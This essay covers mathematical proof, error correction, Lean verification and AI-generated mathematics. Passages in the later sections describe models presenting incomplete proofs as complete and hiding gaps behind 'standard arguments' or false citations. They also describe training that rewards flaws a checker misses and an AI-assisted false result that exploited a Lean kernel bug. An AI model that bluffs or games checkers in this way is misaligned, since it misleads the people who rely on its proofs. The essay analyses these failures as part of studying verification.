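Mathematicians don't always agree quickly. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki released a long argument that he said proved the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of numbers a, b and c where a + b = c. Scientific American's *Okay, Maybe Proofs Aren't Dying After All* calls the debate over his argument an interesting test case. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix argued that a central step did not follow. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory, and a Kyoto journal published the argument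 in 2021. For years afterwards, a group around Mochizuki accepted it while most other number theorists did not.

This is the kind of split that Azzouni considers rare in mathematics. Unlike the sides in a religious schism, both sides accepted the same logic and thought the other had made a mistake. But a shared logic didn't lead to agreement when few people understood the definitions.

### Why people can often repair a broken proof

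In logic, a single contradiction is enough to prove anything. Suppose we had shown both that 7 is prime and that 7 is not prime. Since 7 is prime, the statement "either 7 is prime or 1 = 2" is true. But since 7 is also not prime, it follows that 1 = 2. A false theorem that mathematicians use as a premise could in principle invalidate every result they prove from it.

The mathematician David Bessis discusses a theorem that Jan-Erik Roos published in 1961 and that Amnon Neeman showed to be false about forty years later. The consequences were limited, and the theorem becomes true with an extra condition. Bessis thinks this is hard to explain if mathematicians only manipulate symbols. In his view, they have concepts in mind that the written proof describes imperfectly, so they can correct the description without losing the idea. He points out that the repaired proof usually resembles the broken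 one, though a completely new proof wouldn't have to.

One of Bessis's readers objected that we should expect errors to stay contained in any consistent and closely connected system. Anyone who used Roos's theorem in a case where it fails would soon have reached a contradiction and discovered the error. The error could therefore go unnoticed for forty years only if people used the theorem just in cases where it holds, and then it would be easy to repair. Bessis replied that people kept to those cases because they understood what the theorem was about, and that a machine making every available deduction would not have done so.

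The reader seems right that the limited damage isn't separate evidence for Bessis's view, because an error that does a lot of damage gets noticed. But the fact that so many people avoided the bad cases for so long still needs an explanation. Understanding is a natural one, and the reader granted that it might be right.

Another reader gave a simpler reason why repaired proofs resemble the originals. If each of the six steps in a proof has an even chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is one in 64. If five are right, a mathematician has to replace only the wrong one, which is far easier than starting again.

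Mathematicians also mostly try to prove statements they already have reason to believe. Suppose they write 100 proofs, 95 of true statements and five of false ones, and a fifth of the proofs of true statements contain a serious error. Those 19 proofs are broken, as are all five proofs of false statements. So 19 of the 24 statements with broken proofs, or about four in five, are true, whether or not the mathematicians had any deep understanding.

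Some theorems become conjectures again, and repairs can be slow. One of Bessis's readers noted that the repair to the theory of divided powers was still unpublished.

### How long errors last

If the connections between results expose errors, then errors should last longest in results that other mathematicians rarely need. These examples fit this fairly well.

| False claim | Published | Corrected |
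|---|---|---|
| A knight can't make a closed tour of a board with three rows (Euler) | 1759 | 1917 |
| 6 is not the sum of two cubes of fractions (Legendre) | 1798 | 1865 |
| A certain count of a knot diagram's crossings never depends on how one draws the knot (Little) | 1900 | 1974 |
| There are 294 groups of order 64; the correct number is 267 (Miller) | 1930 | 1964 |
| A group that matters in the study of four-dimensional spaces has 12 elements; it has 24 (Rokhlin) | 1951 | 1952 |

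Rokhlin found his own error within a year, and the correct value led to an important tool in topology. Little's claim supported a mistake in the published knot tables, which listed one knot twice. Its two drawings had different counts, so by Little's rule they had to show different knots.

Weatherall and Wolfson say they know of no central, widely credited result whose error took more than a century of active research to detect. Euler's error lasted 158 years, but little depended on it.

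An error can be very easy to demonstrate once someone finds it. Gabriel Lamé refuted Legendre by pointing out that (37/21)³ + (17/21)³ = 6, which anyone can check by working out that 50,653 + 4,913 = 55,566 = 6 × 9,261. This may be a large part of why mathematicians give in so readily, since defending Legendre's claim would mean disputing arithmetic that any schoolchild can repeat.

Nobody seems to have reliably measured what fraction of published theorems are false. Lists of famous errors can't be used to calculate it, because they leave out the correct theorems. All 100 well-known theorems that Freek Wiedijk listed as challenges for formalisation now have computer-checked proofs, and Fermat's Last Theorem was the last to get one. But even if 3% of all theorems were false, a random sample of 100 would contain no false ones about 5% of the time. Wiedijk's list also wasn't random, because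 he chose well-known theorems, which mathematicians had already checked more thoroughly than most.

### Proof as a social process

In 1979, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem after it survives a social process. An author explains a proof to colleagues, who look for holes in it. If they find it interesting, they retell it in their own words, simplify it, generalise it and use it in other work. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis opposed plans to prove computer programs correct because they thought the proofs would be too long and dull for anyone to read or reuse.

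Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, once obtained contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's, though both had every reason to look for one. A third group then produced another proof, which tipped the balance toward the American result.

The mathematician William Thurston wrote in a 1994 essay that mathematics is reliable mainly because mathematicians think carefully and critically about ideas, and only to a small extent because they check formal arguments. He also thought that mathematicians want understanding more than answers. For example, people who have just got access to a computer may print the first 10,000 prime numbers, then discover that they didn't really want the list. He thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's computer proof arose because people wanted to understand why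 four colours are enough, and had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

Thurston worried that giving credit only for theorems hides the value of shared understanding. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis adds that this system used to work because solving a famous conjecture nearly always required a new idea, and argues that AI has broken this link. *As Thurston Says* criticises writers on education for drawing general conclusions from remarks by famous mathematicians. Thurston's essay is better evidence of what one great mathematician valued than of why mathematics is reliable.

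A social account also has to explain why the process leads mathematicians to accept true results. Theologians and literary critics also explain, criticise and retell one another's arguments, but they don't reach the same agreement. Mathematicians don't think that acceptance by the community makes a proof correct. Kempe's proof was accepted until 1890, yet they say it had been wrong all along, and Heawood could show this by himself with one map. The social process is therefore best understood as a way of finding errors. It works well in mathematics because a person who finds an error can usually show it to someone else.

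### Whether a proof has to be formally correct

Weatherall and Wolfson argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value. A proof is formally correct if people can translate it into a formal system. It has epistemic value if it does what mathematicians want proofs to do, which includes justifying belief in a theorem and helping them understand the subject.

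The argument against sufficiency is easy to accept. A program could produce valid proofs of trivial statements forever, and mathematicians would learn nothing from them. Even a proof of an important theorem may add little if nobody can follow it. For example, The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard checked the code for the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it. Defenders of the standard view can accept all this, and Avigad himself has written about the value of understanding.

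The claim that formal correctness isn't necessary is more controversial, and Weatherall and Wolfson defend it in three ways. First, there is no single system in which every good proof must be formalisable. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so Gerhard Gentzen had to go beyond Peano arithmetic to prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Logicians still value his proof. But Weatherall and Wolfson accept that people could probably formalise any widely accepted proof in some system, which is all that most versions of the standard view require.

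Second, mathematicians don't wait for a formal proof before they accept a result, and they almost never settle a dispute by producing one. They look for counterexamples and try the new method on problems they already understand. This fairly describes most of the history of mathematics, but there are exceptions. When Thomas Hales proved in 1998 that the usual way of stacking oranges is the densest possible, the referees could not fully check his long computer calculations, so he organised a formal proof, which his team completed in 2014. The practice may also be changing. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

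Third, incorrect proofs can be valuable. In 1895 Henri Poincaré published *Analysis Situs*, which founded algebraic topology and contained many errors. He wrongly claimed that any three-dimensional space with the same homology (an algebraic measure) as the sphere must be a sphere. He later found a counterexample and replaced the claim with a better question, now called the Poincaré conjecture, which guided topologists for a century. Weatherall and Wolfson think mistakes like this contribute to mathematical knowledge in the same way correct proofs do.

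A defender of the standard view can reply that Poincaré's argument was valuable as a source of questions but failed as a proof. It gave nobody a good reason to believe its conclusion, which was false. Weatherall and Wolfson agree that a wrong proof can't justify anything on its own. They think justification comes from the whole process of testing, correcting and connecting results, and that the final proof is only one product of this process. The disagreement is then partly about words, as John Burgess and Silvia De Toffoli have said of many disputes over the standard view. One side is asking what makes a finished proof a good reason to believe a theorem, and the other is asking what makes proving things worthwhile.

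Disagreement remains about whether formal logic or mathematical practice comes first. Weatherall and Wolfson regard logic as a mathematical theory of how mathematicians reason, much as astronomy is a theory of how planets move. Mercury departs slightly from the orbit that Newton's theory predicts, which shows a flaw in the theory. Likewise, if mathematicians accepted a proof that didn't fit any known formal system, logicians would try to build one that it did fit. On this view, correct proofs can be formalised because logicians designed their systems to accommodate them.

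This explains the fit with older mathematics better than the fit with what came later. The usual axioms of set theory were largely in place by the 1920s, and mathematicians have since created new fields without revising those axioms much. If logicians had only adjusted their systems to match existing practice, we would expect new practice to conflict with those systems more often. Weatherall and Wolfson could answer that mathematicians now learn to write proofs that fit the axioms. But then formal correctness would have become one of the standards that guide mathematicians' work, and not just a description of it.

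Weatherall and Wolfson make a stronger case about trust in the formal systems themselves. Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from a few logical axioms, and in 1902, as his second volume was being printed, Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the axioms led to a contradiction. Frege's derivations could follow his rules and still establish nothing, since the same axioms would also prove that 1 = 2. A formal proof is only as reliable as the system it uses, and mathematicians can't establish that a system is consistent without relying on something outside it. Their confidence in Peano arithmetic comes partly from Gentzen's proof, partly from understanding how the axioms describe the whole numbers, and partly from long use without a contradiction. Nelson's claim to have found a contradiction was therefore worth checking.

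## Plausible mathematical text and checked proof

An argument can read exactly like a proof and still be wrong, as an old trick shows:

1. Let a and b both be 1, so that a = b.
2. Multiply both sides by a, which gives a² = ab.
3. Subtract b² from both sides, which gives a² − b² = ab − b².
4. Factorise both sides, which gives (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b).
5. Cancel a − b, which gives a + b = b.
6. Put the numbers back in, which gives 2 = 1.

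The fifth step divides by zero. But textbooks usually cancel a common factor after a line like the fourth, so a language model trained on textbooks will probably give this step a high probability.

The probability of a whole text under a model is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. It measures how well the text fits patterns the model learned in training. It doesn't test whether every step of a proof follows from what came before, which a valid proof requires. Accepting only very probable texts wouldn't help. A correct proof of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, and a faulty copy with "<" instead of "≤" on one line may be just as probable.

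Training on checked answers changes these probabilities. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a checker marks them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Suppose this raises the share of valid proofs from 10% to 80%. The model is far more useful, but someone who asks it for one proof still has a 20% chance of getting an invalid one, which may look as convincing as a valid one.

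What the model learns also depends on what the checker looks at. Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which happens to be right. A checker that sees only final answers will reward this method, although it turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. If the checker is a hurried reader or another language model, training will also reward arguments whose flaws it tends to miss. Even a perfect checker, if used only in training, doesn't guarantee that the model's next proof will be correct, so someone still has to run the checker on that proof.

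### Experts mark informal proofs

Olympiad problems gave early evidence of how often models' informal proofs are right. For *Proof or Bluff?*, in the spring of 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues asked experienced judges to mark models' solutions to the six new problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the marks and the other models less than 5%, yet the models nearly always presented their solutions as complete. That July, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned 35 of 42 marks on the International Mathematical Olympiad's problems, enough for a gold medal.

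Olympiad problems have short solutions that use fairly elementary methods. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians began testing AI systems on research problems. *First Proof* (2026) set ten questions from the authors' own work and posted the encrypted answers online. Anyone could try the questions, and nobody formally marked the results.

The second batch, in June, was a controlled test. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, collected ten solved but unpublished problems with proofs of at most eight pages. They first gave the problems to several leading models for 30 minutes each, and no model solved any. They then ran four systems themselves, allowing 24 hours and no human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times, split up the work and check it.

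Thirty experts marked the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections. Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system. One solution, to a problem about random processes, took a new approach that impressed the referees. No system made real progress on a problem in metric geometry. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best system's score as "six or seven".

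The referees often found that solutions covered the routine parts of an argument in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest step. Some solutions used the phrase "standard arguments" to justify a key claim, and others cited papers that didn't contain the result. Published proofs use the same phrase when a step really is standard, so the phrase can make a gap look like an ordinary omission.

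For the third batch, in October 2026, thirty reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, each from −1 to 1. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, wrong solutions could score below zero for correctness, while blank answers and partial results acknowledged as such scored zero. If a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, a system with a chance p of being right would average p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so answering would score better than leaving a blank only if p were above one half.

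| System | Main models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | The model alone | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

The scores come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), and the models from First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). Siege submitted only five solutions, but choosing which problems to answer didn't make its answers more reliable than GPT-6 Astra's. MerLean did worse than one of its own models alone, so adding a harness doesn't always help. ProofCouncil did better than GPT-6 Astra but cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for Astra (First Proof, 2026).

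Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. But a solution counted as correct could still contain minor errors, and reviewers considered the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. With only ten problems, a system that gets seven right could have a true success rate from about 35% to 93%. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the second and third batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

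Success was much rarer on problems that nobody had solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) asked five models to prove or disprove 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, using Lean and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra settled 3% of them, and the other four models settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom argue that announcements of AI successes usually leave out the problems that a system failed to solve, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

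### How a proof assistant checks a proof

In Lean, someone first writes the theorem as a formal statement, such as "for all natural numbers m and n, if m and n are odd, then m + n is even". A person or a model then supplies a derivation. A small program called the kernel checks whether every step follows Lean's rules and whether the derivation's conclusion is the original statement.

A simpler statement, 2 + 2 = 4, shows what a step looks like. Lean builds the natural numbers from zero and an operation S that gives the next number, so 1 is S(0), 2 is S(1) and so on. Two rules define addition:

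- n + 0 = n
- n + S(m) = S(n + m)

Since the second 2 is S(1), the second rule turns 2 + 2 into S(2 + 1). Since 1 is S(0), the same rule turns this into S(S(2 + 0)). The first rule then gives S(S(2)), which is 4. If someone submits a proof of 2 + 2 = 5, the kernel computes both sides, gets different numbers and rejects the proof.

Long proofs are tedious to write at this level of detail, so users write short commands, called tactics, and Lean expands each one into basic steps. To prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even, the user supplies the number a + b + 1, and one tactic proves that (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1). Tactics can be complicated and contain bugs, but the kernel checks the steps they produce, so an ordinary bug leads to a rejected proof rather than a false theorem.

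The rules come from type theory, a foundation for mathematics that differs from the more familiar set theory. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) cites a 1997 paper that shows how to translate between the two when some extra axioms are added to set theory. Mathematicians who trust set theory with these axioms therefore have good reason to trust Lean's logic.

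Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand. Hales's formal proof about stacking oranges was about 500,000 lines long and took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Claude wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The check works the same way for both proofs and doesn't depend on how they were found.

### Checks for honest and dishonest code

How much checking a proof needs depends on whether its author might have tried to cheat. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-generated code as potentially malicious and describes four levels of checking.

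| Check | What it can catch | What one still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Unfinished steps in this proof | The libraries the proof uses |
| List of axioms | Gaps and extra assumptions in those libraries | The honesty of the libraries' authors |
| Recheck of the stored proof | Theorems added without the kernel's approval | That nobody tampered with the stored files or changed what the statement means |
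| Comparison with a separate copy of the statement | A proof of a different statement, or code that attacks the system | The copied statement, Lean's logic and the checking programs |

The list of axioms matters because Lean lets people put the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof and continue. A theorem can appear complete while depending on an unproved lemma, but the missing proof will show up in the list as an extra axiom.

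The kernel can have bugs too. *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) describes the repair of a bug that let a dishonest program get a false theorem accepted. Ramana Kumar discovered the bug, and Kiran Gopinathan reported it to Lean's developers. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian relays that Kumar had published an invalid, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that relied on the bug. Separately written checkers reduce this risk because they are less likely to have the same bug.

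### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean gives 3 − 5 = 0 on natural numbers, which have no negatives. Every subtraction has to return a natural number, so Lean's *Natural numbers* defines the result as 0 whenever the second number is larger. The documentation of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, calls this 0 a "garbage value".

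The definition is consistent, but it makes some familiar statements false. For example, a − b + b = a fails when a is 3 and b is 5, because 3 − 5 + 5 is 0 + 5 = 5. It also makes strange statements provable, such as "there are numbers a and b with a smaller than b and a − b = 0". The proof is valid, but anyone who reads the minus sign in the usual way will misunderstand what it proves. If the author declares 3 and 5 to be integers, Lean gives −2 for 3 − 5.

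Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a similar example with Fermat's Last Theorem. A natural way to state the theorem is "aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and every n ≥ 3". But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false.

People usually notice this kind of mistake because nobody can prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If an author means to assume that n is greater than 5 but accidentally also assumes that n is less than 3, no number meets both conditions, so Lean will accept a proof of anything about such numbers.

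Checking a statement that involves many definitions can be a lot of work. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. According to Xena, the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and no human is known to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. Xena describes the proof itself as the best evidence that the statement is right, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

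### The Riemann hypothesis

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was much easier to trust. The hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, have real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood ones. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described a formal version in Mathlib more than a year before anyone had a proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone could easily write a complicated formula, name it after the Riemann hypothesis and prove that instead. Using an existing, vetted statement protects against this.

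On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released the proof he had found with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it came with a four-page note and no paper. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, nearly seven times as much code as Mathlib.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the certification, which rests on four findings:

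- Experts in Lean and number theory had already checked the statement in Mathlib.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem if set theory is sound. The checkers read a plain export of the proof, so harmful code in the original files couldn't affect them. Checking a proof this way provides much stronger independence than asking several language models for their opinions. But the checkers all relied on the same statement, and none could have detected an error in it, which is why the earlier vetting mattered.

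In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes his own check of the proof at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis, for functions that describe how primes are spread among sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ...

### What mathematicians had gained, and what they lacked

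Mathematicians could immediately use the theorem. Many published results began "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and they now hold without the condition. In 1976, for instance, Lowell Schoenfeld showed that the hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to x can be from a standard estimate, li(x). For x of at least 2,657, the difference is less than

√x · ln x / 8π.

For x = 10⁴⁰, the estimate is about 1.1 × 10³⁸ and the limit on its error is about 3.7 × 10²⁰, so the estimate is accurate to about three parts in a billion billion. Mathematicians know this from the certificate even if they haven't read the proof.

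Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, call this "knowledge", meaning results available to mathematicians together with the evidence for them. They distinguish it from three other parts of mathematical work. Understanding is a grasp of how ideas depend on one another that is clear enough to ask useful questions about them. Making sense is slower and larger in scale, and means fitting whole bodies of results into the rest of mathematics, which may have to change to accommodate them. Figuring out means finding the concepts and questions that turn a confused situation into one that people can investigate.

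Hadari and Koberda give non-Euclidean geometry as one example of making sense. In the nineteenth century, Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai found that a consistent geometry can break Euclid's rule about parallel lines. Mathematicians then had to revise their idea of what a geometry is, which led to new subjects. As an example of figuring out, Hadari and Koberda cite Robert Langlands's seventeen-page letter to André Weil. The letter proposed links between distant areas of mathematics, and mathematicians are still working on those links.

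According to Hadari and Koberda, mathematicians could publicly justify accepting the Riemann hypothesis once the certification was released. They still had to work out why the argument works, which of its ideas matter and where else those ideas might lead.

Rubinstein's site shows the beginning of that work. By 22 November he had used three AI tools to draft a 265-page guide to the proof for the original zeta function. The draft derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two further estimates, but its argument for the main inequality relies on thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the formal proof with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. It also passed the checks, so most of the original length was evidently unnecessary, but a short formal proof can still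 be hard to learn from.

The gap between knowing a theorem and understanding it is older than AI. The computer proof of the four-colour theorem drew the same complaint in 1976. Hadari and Koberda acknowledge that their four categories overlap. For example, a mathematician who finds the central idea in 17 million lines would be both understanding a proof and figuring something out. The distinction is still useful because the certificate completed one part of the work in a day and did almost nothing for the rest.

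### OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written papers on open problems. Xena counts 722 papers, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems, since some problems had several papers. OpenAI reported full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are about 9% of those it tried. Few other announcements of AI results in mathematics make this calculation possible.

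Checking found some faults within days. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics. Xena attributes the three withdrawals to a sign error and notes that none of those papers came with Lean code. Readers had not yet checked most of the papers, so these counts are not error rates, and more errors may be found.

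The Lean code needs careful reading too. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, in full generality, but its code proves only a corollary. A reader who sees a paper with accepted Lean code could easily assume that the code covers the main result, though OpenAI never said that it did in every case.

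According to Xena, there is no particular reason to expect the remaining checks to fail. But as of mid-November many had not been done, although anyone with the skill and a large enough computer could do them.

Some enthusiasts responded to the release by calling for AI to formalise all of mathematics as soon as possible. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support the goal but warn that haste could do "lasting damage". The unchecked definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups suggest one way this could happen. If thousands of later theorems used a subtly wrong definition, Lean would accept them all, and someone would have to work out which still hold under the right one.

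### More papers than readers

People can't read informal proofs as fast as models now write them. First Proof's thirty referees met for two days to mark the 39 solutions of the second batch, which is about a day and a half of work per solution. At that rate, one person would need about five working years to mark OpenAI's 722 papers. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 to produce.

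A large increase in wrong papers also makes acceptance by referees a less reliable sign that a paper is correct. Suppose referees accept every correct paper and miss the error in a tenth of the wrong ones. If 90 of 100 submissions are correct, they will accept 91 papers, of which one is wrong. If papers become easier to generate and submissions rise to 1,000, of which only 100 are correct, the same referees will accept 190 papers, of which 90 are wrong.

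arXiv, the server where mathematicians and other scientists post papers before publication, has responded with a cap on submissions. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has introduced new rules for its 2027 meeting.

A cap can reduce the number of papers, but it doesn't test whether a proof is correct or whether the authors understand it. A conference could test their understanding by asking them live questions about their work. This would be a better test than a prepared talk, because an author could recite a script that a model wrote.

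### Can a generator and a checker replace the community?

If the mathematical community's main job is to find errors, a model that writes proofs and a sound program that checks them may already do that job, and may even do it better. Mathematicians accepted Kempe's faulty proof for eleven years, and Voevodsky blamed his own uncorrected errors partly on readers who trusted his reputation. The programs that checked the Riemann hypothesis took about a day and had no information about anyone's reputation.

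But these programs could do this only because people had already agreed on a formal statement. Someone also had to decide that the question was worth asking and develop the zeta function to state it. Weatherall and Wolfson count such work as part of what makes mathematics valuable, whether or not it leads to a correct proof. A generator and a checker given a fixed statement do none of this work, so they achieve only part of what the community does.

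But people may not need to do the rest themselves. AI tools helped write Rubinstein's guide, and an AI-generated library supplied the definitions for Axiom's theorem. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for measuring how well AI systems invent conjectures, definitions or frameworks. So there is good evidence that current systems can prove difficult theorems, but much less about whether they can set the direction of a field.

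López-Corona (2026), in *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics*, argues that people and software can together be responsible for a proof, as long as the people can trace where the result came from, reconstruct its decisive reasoning, diagnose errors, stop its release and answer for it in public. The Riemann proof was released without a paper, so the release didn't show whether anyone could reconstruct the decisive reasoning. These conditions concern who can take responsibility for a result, not whether it is correct, and the theorem is true regardless.

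Others argue that it doesn't matter where a result came from once someone has checked it. Hadari and Koberda consider two papers with the same theorems and proofs, one written by a person who used no AI and one by a machine. If one paper is correct, so is the other.

Once a theorem has been fully checked, the origin of its proof doesn't affect whether it is true. Before the check, the origin matters a great deal, because a proof deserves more confidence if its source is usually right. The origin also affects which checks are necessary. A mathematician who trusts a colleague's Lean file may need to check only which axioms it uses, but would need to compare an unreviewed file from a model with a separate copy of the theorem's statement.

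Even after a proof has been checked, its origin matters to anyone who wants to learn about its author. A paper used to be fairly good evidence that its author understood the argument, because it was hard to write one otherwise. A Lean certificate is no evidence of the author's understanding. Hadari and Koberda cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who points out that institutions have long treated mathematical writing as a sign of both progress and expertise and must now judge the two separately.
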